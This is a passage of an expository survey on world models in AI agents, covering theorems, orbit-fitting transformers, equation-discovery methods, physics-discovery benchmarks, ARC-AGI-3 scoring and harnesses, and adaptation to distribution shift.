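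The same result holds when the state is hidden, even if every state looks identical and the agent never knows where it is. This is possible because the proof defines goals in terms of the true states and sets no time limit. The agent only needs to know which goal is more likely. After its first choice, it can move at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result may fail if delay is penalized, and that it does fail for some environments if the goals concern only what the agent can observe. Most practical tasks have deadlines, so the extension is less relevant to them than its title suggests.

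The two theorems show that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model. They do not show that the agent uses this model to plan, or that it has discovered the physical laws behind the model's probabilities. Zhu describes a robot model, Fast-WAM, that learns to predict video during training but can act without predicting future frames, and performs about as well as models that predict them. The theorems also do not explain how to build a general agent. If anything, they imply that this will be hard, because learning to act well on long and varied goals is at least as hard as learning how the environment works.

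### Whether language models have one

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, argues that language models lack the kind of world model that planning requires. He set out an alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and V-JEPA 2 follows its approach. He has since left Meta to found a company that builds world models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

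LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about objects, because nobody needs to write down that a pushed cup slides, and that a young child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. He also argues that a model that only predicts the next token does not work out the consequences of its actions before choosing one, and that its errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being a fatal mistake, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37 percent chance of containing none.

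The argument about errors is the weakest, because it assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. A model can find a mistake by checking its reasoning or running the program it has written, then go back and fix it, much as V-JEPA 2 corrects its course after a new observation.

Zhu gives a reason to think that a model can learn the consequences of actions by predicting tokens. In a record that alternates actions and observations, the same training objective teaches a policy when the model predicts the next action and the dynamics when it predicts the observation that follows. Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from game records, developed an internal representation of the board. The strongest language models in *ExplorationBench* also learned their altered programming language largely by experiment.

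The theorem supports this side only if a language model can achieve a wide enough range of long goals in an environment, in which case it must contain a model of that environment. LeCun can reply that language models cannot achieve that range of goals in the physical world. Zhu also concedes that ordinary training on text does not guarantee good predictions about unfamiliar actions or distant consequences.

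LeCun's case is stronger on physical detail. When Hafner and colleagues trained agents to copy human *Minecraft* players, the agent that started from Dreamer 4's world model did better than the one that started from Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3 had been trained with far more data and computing power. The claim that language models have no world model at all is hard to defend, but what they learn from text and still images seems too coarse for controlling a hand or a pickaxe. Genie 4 combines the two approaches, using a video model to generate each moment and language models to keep track of what should happen next.

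## Fitting observations and discovering physical laws

A system can predict what happens next without having found the law behind it. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Anyone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict its future ones very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls any two bodies together:

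F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one planet and one sun, the ellipse and the formula give the same predictions. Now suppose a second star as heavy as the sun arrives, three times as far from the sun as the planet is. When the planet passes between the stars, it is twice as far from the new star as from the sun, so the new star pulls on it a quarter as hard. Newton's formula still gives the planet's path, but the fitted ellipse has no place for a second star.

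If a planet always stays at distance 1 from its sun, a force of 1/r² and a force of 1/r are always equal, so more observations of that planet cannot distinguish the two laws. That requires a planet at another distance, such as 2, where the forces would be 1/4 and 1/2. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) proposes a test built on this problem. It keeps one law fixed and switches between observations that can identify the law and observations that provably cannot. In the second case, an agent fails because the data are insufficient, a possibility that designers of earlier AI scientists apparently did not check.

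### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a transformer Kepler's task. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, leaving out the weak pull between planets. The transformer learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen (R² above 0.9999).

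Vafa and colleagues then examined how the network extrapolated from small amounts of new data. Every learner has to make assumptions to extrapolate, so its guesses reveal its assumptions. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets, each pairing orbits with a different simple function of that state, and trained the network further on each. If the network had organised its knowledge around the Newtonian state, it should have given similar answers for similar states. But it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

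They also trained the network to output the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that summarised its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and not on distance. For a comparison model given the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Networks trained on Othello games had a similar weakness. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had not needed to tell the two boards apart to predict legal moves.

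Part of the trouble with the orbits was their encoding. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the network never learned an accurate map of space, which it would need to work out a force that depends on distance. They used the raw coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training to keep small errors from growing.

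Their network predicted orbits well, but it had rediscovered Kepler rather than Newton. When it could use 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the pattern reversed and it encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999. A standard approximation for a short time step Δt shows why two positions encourage this:

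r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The only remaining unknown is the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

The networks with longer histories made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing on accuracy alone would therefore have picked a network that was further from Newton's law. The repair, limiting the network to two positions, also relied on prior knowledge. It assumes that the motion follows a second-order equation, and the researchers found the force inside the network because they already knew to look for it.

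### Physics in generated video

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues ran a similar test on video generators, which they trained on simulated shapes that moved, collided and fell under exact laws. The models were accurate at speeds within the training range, and they handled new combinations of familiar objects better after seeing more combinations. They failed at speeds outside that range, and larger models and more data did not fix this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching colour first, then size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model could turn a blue ball into a square.

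Commercial generators have since become far more convincing. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits Google's Veo 3 with clips of a basketball bouncing downstairs that respect gravity and conserve momentum. But such clips show familiar events, and the tests for them are coarse. *WorldModelBench* (2025) awards one point for each of five rules a clip obeys, including that objects do not float, pass through one another or start moving without a force. A ball dropped from 2 metres lands after 0.64 seconds. If gravity were a fifth weaker, it would land after 0.71 seconds, less than two frames of film later, and the clip would probably still get the point.

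A generated video can also look physically correct because the prompt describes what should happen. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a user asks for a falling apple, the apple may fall only because the prompt included the fall. The survey *World Models* concludes that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce its laws. A better test would ask for a ball dropped on a planet with unusual gravity and measure how fast it falls.

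### Searching for explicit equations

Other methods search directly for a formula that a person can read. The most general is symbolic regression, which Vafa and colleagues used to summarise their network's forces. Suppose we want to find how the length of a planet's year, T, depends on its average distance from the sun, a, with both measured relative to Earth's:

1. The program generates random formulas from a, some constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and powers.
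2. It scores each formula by its error on the data, with a penalty for length. Jupiter has a = 5.20 and T = 11.86. The formula T = a gives 5.20, T = a² gives 27.0, and T = a^1.5 gives 11.86.
3. It keeps the best formulas and makes new ones by changing a symbol or swapping parts between two of them.
4. It repeats this many times and reports the best formula it found at each length.

The number of formulas to search grows very quickly with their length. Three starting symbols and four operations that each join two expressions give about 31 million formulas with five operations and 3 × 10¹⁵ with ten, although many are equivalent.

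In 2009 Cornell researchers gave one of these programs data on a pendulum's motion, and it found Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum, according to Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2*. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark later generated data from 100 formulas in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and their program recovered all 100, as Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything* reported. But that program started with the right variables, whereas Kepler had to decide that a planet's average distance from the Sun was worth comparing with the length of its year.

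Sparse identification, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016, is much faster because it only chooses from a list. Suppose a weight on a spring has position x and velocity v, and we want an equation for its acceleration. The program estimates v and the acceleration from successive positions, then finds the combination of listed terms, say 1, x, v, x², xv and v², that best fits the data. The result might be

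acceleration = 0.01 − 3.97x − 0.22v + 0.02x² − 0.01xv + 0.01v²

The program removes every term whose coefficient has a magnitude below a threshold such as 0.1 and fits the rest again, which might give −4.00x − 0.20v. The first term is the pull of the spring and the second is friction. The method assumes that the true equation has few terms and that they are all on the list, so it could never find an inverse-square law with this list. Noise is also a problem. If each position can be off by a millimetre and the readings are a hundredth of a second apart, the estimated velocity can be off by 20 centimetres per second.

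A program search can look for any rule that a computer can follow, and it favours the rule that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the program and the corrections needed to turn its predictions into the actual observations. Suppose a 40-bit law needs 5 bits of correction per reading and a 400-bit law needs 4.9. The simple law gives the shorter description for 1,000 readings (5,040 bits against 5,300), but the complicated law gives the shorter one for 10,000 (49,400 bits against 50,040). AIXI's prior also favours short programs, but a practical search has to examine far fewer of them.

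In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a search of this kind with no neural network. It changes its programs by trial and error, guided by hand-written pattern detectors, and keeps many candidate explanations rather than only the best. One version rediscovered known differential equations from physics, biology and business using a small number of noisy measurements. The detectors contain much human knowledge about which patterns matter, which makes the search computationally feasible.

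### Experiments in worlds with altered laws

Newton's law of gravity appears many times in language models' training data, so a model that states it may only be recalling it. Tianshi Zheng and colleagues therefore built NewtonBench from altered laws. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the benchmark's 324 tasks, which cover 12 areas of physics and keep the units of each equation consistent. For example, gravity might fall off as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². The agent chooses two masses and a distance, receives the force, and must find the formula within a limited number of queries. Harder tasks place the altered law in a system with several other equations.

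*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) scores whether an agent found the right law separately from how well its formula predicts. A language model judges whether the formula has the same form as the true one, whatever the values of its constants, and a program measures the formula's error on 5,000 new inputs. A formula can do well on one score and badly on the other. For example, a pendulum formula with θ in place of sin θ has the wrong form, but θ and sin θ differ by only about 0.5 percent for angles up to 10 degrees.

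Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025. The best could find altered laws, but their success fell steeply as the surrounding system became more complicated, and even a little noise lowered it a lot. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them perform worse, because they began fitting formulas too early and stopped exploring.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) lets models explore simulated rooms, most of which break one law of physics. One room has ordinary physics and a grey tile that does nothing, which should expose a model that reports a hidden law in every room.

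WorldTest tests what an agent has learned about an environment without requiring a formula. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, let people and models explore 43 small grid worlds for as long as they liked, with no goal or reward. Each world had three tests: fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule changes, and reach a target arrangement. Knowing only how to score points would not have helped an agent in these tests.

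People beat all five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on every type of test. They also experimented differently. About an eighth of their distinct actions were resets, which return the world to its starting position, and another eighth were waits to see what would happen. Together, the two made up no more than 7 percent of any model's, and Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset at all in 31 of the worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, like an experimenter changing one thing at a time. The models often kept applying the rules they had learned even when the test contradicted them.

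The comparison somewhat favors people, because Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. The gap has probably narrowed since then, as all five models date from 2025 and the strongest newer ones learned a great deal by experimenting in *ExplorationBench*.

More recent evidence suggests that prediction is no longer the main weakness. *EurekaBench* (October 2026) tests agents on scientific problems such as how turbulence affects the power of a fusion reactor. The strongest agents predicted about as accurately as human scientists but scored far lower on whether their proposed mechanisms led to scientific insights. Insights are harder to grade than predictions, but the result is consistent with the orbit experiments, in which accurate prediction did not require the right mechanism.

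### Calculating within a known theory

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, appears to show the opposite. It collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with web access, solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the physicists found errors in their own solutions. Astra still solved 46 without web access, so it had evidently memorised much of the literature.

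One problem concerns black holes in a space with four dimensions. The solver has to adapt the equations from a published paper on the five-dimensional case, write a program to solve them, and handle the points where they break down. This takes skill, and two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. But the solver is given the theory, which determines a single answer.

In the problem that Astra missed, the agent has to work in the other direction. It is given a curve and must find a differential equation that would produce it, with at most five terms and round-number coefficients. None of the five agents solved it. Chandra and colleagues admit that the question involves some wordplay, so one failure is weak evidence. Still, the problem illustrates how the two kinds of work differ. Newton's law and a starting position determine one orbit, but many laws can produce the same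 stretch of orbit, so someone looking for the right law has to decide which other observations would distinguish them.

Chandra and colleagues also point out that a physicist must construct a theory and decide what to ask of it before there is a well-defined calculation to do. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck. They wrote in October that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that by late November AI systems had helped produce a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory, though people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Unlike the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that same month, a theory of gravity has to match observations as well as be validly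 derived.

### What Einstein knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed testing for this ability by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis calls for this "Einstein Test" while also forecasting that human-level AI will arrive within two to three years.

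The model would have very little data to fit. The best clue in 1911 was that Mercury's orbit rotates by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's law predicts. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall had proposed that gravity weakens with r^(2+δ) instead of r². Under this law, a nearly circular orbit rotates by about πδ radians per revolution. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions a century, so δ = 0.00000016 accounts for the whole discrepancy. A program looking for a short formula that fits Mercury's orbit could have found the same one and stopped, but the Moon's motion ruled it out. General relativity explains Mercury's orbit without adjusting any exponent, and it also predicts how far the sun bends starlight, which astronomers confirmed in 1919.

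In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind uses this history to argue that language models could not have done what Einstein did. Zahavy accepts that a model could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But the assumptions did not follow from earlier theory, and the data were too scarce to suggest them, so Einstein had to invent an explanation. Zahavy thinks that language models lack a mechanism for this and that physically accurate world models might supply one. The history supports the claim that fitting data was not enough, but it does not establish that language models can never invent an explanation. They do form and test hypotheses about unfamiliar rules when experiments are easy to run.

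Nobody has reported a model that passes Hassabis's test, but several groups have trained models on old text. *GPT-1905* has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 40 billion tokens published before 1905, so it would have to discover special relativity first. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) comes closest to the right date. The model in *Introducing talkie* has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, but its text runs to the end of 1930 and so includes general relativity.

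The closest thing to an attempt concerns quantum physics instead. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900, then trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that the physics of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on its developers' physics evaluation, and a later version did better. However, the developers chose the observations knowing which ones had overturned the old physics, and identifying those observations is a large part of the discovery. A model trained on text from before 1911 could get similar help from anyone who writes its prompts or grades its answers. It could also fail just because it had too little training data, since today's leading models learn from many trillions of tokens and far less text survives from before 1911.

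## ARC-AGI-3: games that do not state their rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests discovery on a much smaller scale, with newly invented computer games. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal, so they have to work out how each game works and what counts as winning.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and the game responds with a new picture or a short animation. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

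The designers left out anything a player could know from culture, such as letters, numbers, pictures of keys or the convention that green means "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The designers also treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both could be at most half as long as two separate programs.

### One game, key by key

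The public game ls20 opens on a maze containing a small block, a box with a shape inside it and one other marked tile. A second shape sits in the corner of the screen, and a bar runs along the edge. The first level might go like this:

1. The player presses a key. The block moves one step and the bar gets shorter. The other keys move the block in other directions, and walls stop it. The block is probably the player's, and the bar probably limits the number of moves.
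2. The player steers the block to the box, but it can't get in. The shape in the box looks like the one in the corner, except that it is turned a different way.
3. The player tries the marked tile. The shape in the corner makes a quarter turn.
4. If the two shapes still don't match, the player steps off the tile and on again until they do.
5. The player returns to the box. This time the block can enter, and the level ends.

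A player who runs out of moves loses one of three lives. Later levels add tiles that change the corner shape in other ways, so the player has to plan a route that makes all the changes before the bar runs out.

The second step fails, but the failure suggests that matching the shapes is the goal. Pressing keys at random wins this level once in 355 attempts, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Beyond the opening levels, the designers accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

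### Scoring agents against people

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game without instructions for up to 30 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of them completed every level, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games does not mean that each person can. The final benchmark has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

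An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two, as the baseline h. An agent that completes the level in a actions gets

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Reasoning and running programs don't count as actions. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47 percent. A further cap stops very efficient play on some levels from making up for levels the agent never completes.

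Squaring makes moderate inefficiency look worse than it is. An agent that completed every level with 26 percent more actions than the baseline would score 63 percent. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

### From half a percent to a perfect score

At launch, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5 percent. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (szatkus, 2026) reproduced ARC Prize's notes on the model in June. According to the notes, it saw objects and systems rather than pictures and got through early levels, but still committed to a wrong sub-goal.

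The large gains came over the next few months. The table gives percentage scores under the two harnesses the foundation now uses. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves.

| Model and date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
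|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3 | 100 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for GPT-6 Astra. The later models' higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent. That list doesn't label the harness, but its score for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard-harness scores for the last three models. The ranking depends on the harness, with Fable 5.2 leading in the standard one and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other.

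Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that ARC Prize revised five metrics after GPT-6 Astra's launch. The main results barely changed, if at all. The launch-day announcement, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, already gave scores of 63 and 99 percent and said that Astra had beaten human performance on 96 percent of levels. The more serious problem was the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. These scores come from different harnesses, and The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, acknowledged that its own launch coverage had compared them without saying so. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

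Some weaker models do much better on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle supplies examples of a hidden rule, than on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small at 81.7 and 2.6 percent. Harness differences may explain part of the gap, but in ARC-AGI-3 a model also has to find its own examples and notice which ones matter.

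### Why memory matters so much

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to two features of the original harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans and conclusions behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which meant that in a long game the model could lose the moves that had revealed the rules. At one character per cell, this limit leaves room for about 42 full screens of 4,096 cells each.

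OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. A model playing ls20 might conclude that the marked tile turns the corner shape. If it loses that conclusion, it has to work it out again from old pictures before choosing its next move. If the pictures are gone too, it has to walk back to the tile, which uses up actions and lowers its score. Like a belief state, a short record of what earlier observations imply can replace most of those observations.

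GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. In the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum, and the cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model needed fewer actions. With the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference. The Next Web reported that Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to none. On games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. The model therefore probably used much of its extra reasoning in the standard harness to recover what it had already worked out.

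ARC Prize had good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses, because a person who knows the games can build their own solutions into the harness, and a high score then measures that person's ingenuity. In early tests described in *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it.

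Memory settings, by contrast, contain nothing about the games. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The Provider Adapter score is therefore a better estimate of how well a model learns a game in normal use. The standard score also reflects how well the model writes notes that are usable without any other memory, which is a useful but separate skill.

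### Writing the rules as a program

Some developers give the model more than a memory. Schema, a harness specialised for these games, has the model write its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action. The method works in a loop:

1. The agent tries a few actions and records every screen.
2. It writes a program that should reproduce those screens.
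3. It runs the program on the whole record. Any wrong prediction shows where the program needs to change.
4. When the program fits the record, the agent searches inside it for a short sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
5. It carries out the plan in the real game and stops to revise the program if a screen differs from the prediction.

For ls20, a first program might move the block unless a wall is in the way, shorten the bar at each step, and turn the corner shape when the block reaches the marked tile. If the bar grows when the block crosses another tile, the program has predicted the wrong screen, and the agent has to add a rule for refills.

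Planning inside the program uses no actions in the game. Twelve moves in four directions give almost 17 million sequences, but most lead to situations the search has already reached. If the maze has 80 positions and the shape can point four ways, there are only 320 combinations to search, ignoring the length of the bar. Once the program is correct, the agent has known rules, certain outcomes and a visible state, so it can search ahead much as a Go program does. An agent of this general design, built around GPT-5.5, completed 15 of the 25 public games, while GPT-5.5 on its own scored 0.4 percent in ARC Prize's test.

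A program can match the record and still be wrong. If the block has always entered the marked tile from the left, the record fits both a rule that the tile always turns the shape and a rule that it does so only when the block enters from the left. The agent has to enter from another side to find out which rule is correct. The record also contains no example of winning until the agent completes a level, so until then the agent has to guess the goal and cannot check its guess against past screens.

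A complete program may not be necessary either. Strands Agents reports that an approach called PRO-LONG, which keeps the full history in a log and retrieves only the relevant parts, scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. Strands Agents builds its own product on this approach, so it has an interest in the result. But Faisal notes that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the ARC Prize paper competition with a similar idea, in which the model writes code to search a complete record of its observations and actions.

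### Small agents without the internet

The main ARC Prize competition, on the data-science site Kaggle, requires agents to run offline on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters before compression. The agent tests a hypothesis about a game with a short batch of actions, then writes the result to a file. Its files list confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and remain available when the model's context window fills up. The agent scored 75.6 percent on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics processor. It did not adjust its weights on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its files and current context.

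The list of rejected hypotheses may counter the tendency, seen in simpler search tasks, to stay close to earlier attempts. But misreading one screen could put a correct rule on that list permanently.

Tufa Labs won the competition with a score of 72.6 percent, but nobody met the conditions for the $700,000 grand prize. In an earlier round, the team used a 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing Python programs. ARC Prize reports that the agent improved with better base models but got worse with the team's hand-designed tools.

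### What kind of uncertainty the games contain

ARC-AGI-3 tests only some of the hurdles that separate Go from ordinary life. Players are not told the rules or the goal, but chance appears to play no part. Before accepting a game, the designers replayed recorded winning and losing runs to check that the same actions produced the same results. They also released a program that scores 100 percent on every public game by replaying human moves, which would not work if outcomes varied between attempts.

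The games contain some hidden state. The designers' testing software identified each position by both its picture and its hidden state, and objects may cover one another. But a player can usually reveal the hidden information by acting, and no opponent is trying to mislead it. Mistakes also do little harm, because the player can restart a level and some games allow an undo. An agent that played these games perfectly might still be unable to bluff, judge a 30 percent chance of rain or recognize when an experiment is too dangerous to try.

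Chollet's reason for testing AI systems on unfamiliar games goes back to his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. By this definition, mastering Stratego after 163 million games is little evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, adds up rewards across environments and makes no deduction for built-in knowledge.

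ARC-AGI-3 implements only part of Chollet's definition. It counts actions in the new game but not the trillions of words a model was trained on beforehand, nor the computation it uses. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent cost about $340 per game, while the human testers earned at most about $20 per game. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar games. Chollet and his colleagues believe this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two ARC-AGI tests. One sign was that Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in a puzzle without being told which stood for which. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but it cannot show how unfamiliar the games are to a model trained on thousands of others.

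ARC Prize's accounts of difficulty don't agree either. In April it called the private games much harder than the public ones, but its current policy treats the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Scores on different sets are therefore a poor basis for comparing agents. ARC Prize also reports a single run for each model instead of an average, so small differences between models may be due to luck.

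Even so, the best models have met the standard the foundation set at launch by matching human efficiency on games they had not seen. In March the foundation wrote that language models' reasoning was still tied to knowledge from their training. That claim is harder to defend now that a model needs fewer actions than the median tester on almost every level. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, as the development of relativity did.

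### Russell's forecast about explicit representations

In 2022 Russell expected AI to turn away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one large network learns the whole path from raw data to output. He thought developers would probably return within a decade to modular systems with clearly defined representations based on logic and probability, and use deep learning mainly to connect those representations to raw data such as images. His reasons included deep learning's unreliability and need for large amounts of data, the value of being able to inspect a system's knowledge, and the importance of prior knowledge for learning from few examples. He added that people need not write these representations by hand, since science is also explicit knowledge and people learned it from data.

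The ARC-AGI-3 results support the claim about representations. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, using logical rules and its own shorthand. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in a single line. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 put tasks into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called Astra's behaviour "extraordinarily vindicating".

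Russell expected deep learning to turn pixels into symbols for a separate reasoning system, but that division of labour has not appeared, at least in these games. A general network chooses the symbols, writes and revises the rules, and usually does the planning as well. ARC Prize does not give models tools for running code by default, so Astra worked with its shorthand inside the same network that had invented it. Schema comes closer to Russell's picture, since an ordinary computer runs and checks the rules, but a language model still writes the program. Tufa Labs' experience with hand-made tools also counts against designing the modules in advance.

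It is also unclear how much Astra depends on its symbols. Its score fell by only about three percentage points when reasoning effort was set to none, a setting that gives a model far less room to work through a game in writing. The notation may help Astra remember, while most of the inference happens in the network's internal activity, where nobody can inspect it in the way Russell hoped. Because the games involve no chance, they also don't test the half of his forecast about probability. Marcus considers the robustness of Astra's symbolic models the key open question and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, where Astra can't check a rule against an exact replay.

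## Adapting when the environment changes

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same each time an agent replays it, but what a café robot has learned may stop being true. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it acts. The robot could face three kinds. It may move to a new café, where the counters and glasses are different but stay as they are. The rubber pads on its gripper may wear down a little every day. Or the owner may replace all the glasses overnight with heavier ones.

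In a new café, the robot has to learn the differences only once. Zhu's formal model covers this case because the environment can differ between episodes but stays fixed within each one. The model covers wear on the robot's pads only if an engineer treats their condition as part of the hidden state. The robot can then track that condition like the rest of the hidden state, provided it knows how pads wear. It usually doesn't know this, and nobody will have told it when to expect new glasses.

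### Why a learner has to discount old data

Suppose the force needed to hold a glass rises by 0.01 newtons a day as the pads wear, and the robot measures it once a day with a typical error of 0.5 newtons. If the force were constant, the robot should average all its measurements. But over 1,000 days the force rises by 10 newtons, and the average is close to the force needed on day 500. That is about 5 newtons too low, and the gap keeps growing as the pads wear further.

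The robot can instead move its estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new measurement, so old measurements gradually lose their influence. If the force rises by c a day, the estimate eventually stays c(1 − α)/α below the true value.

| Method | Lag behind the true force after 1,000 days | Typical error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all measurements | 5.0 N | 0.02 N |
| α = 0.01 | 0.99 N | 0.04 N |
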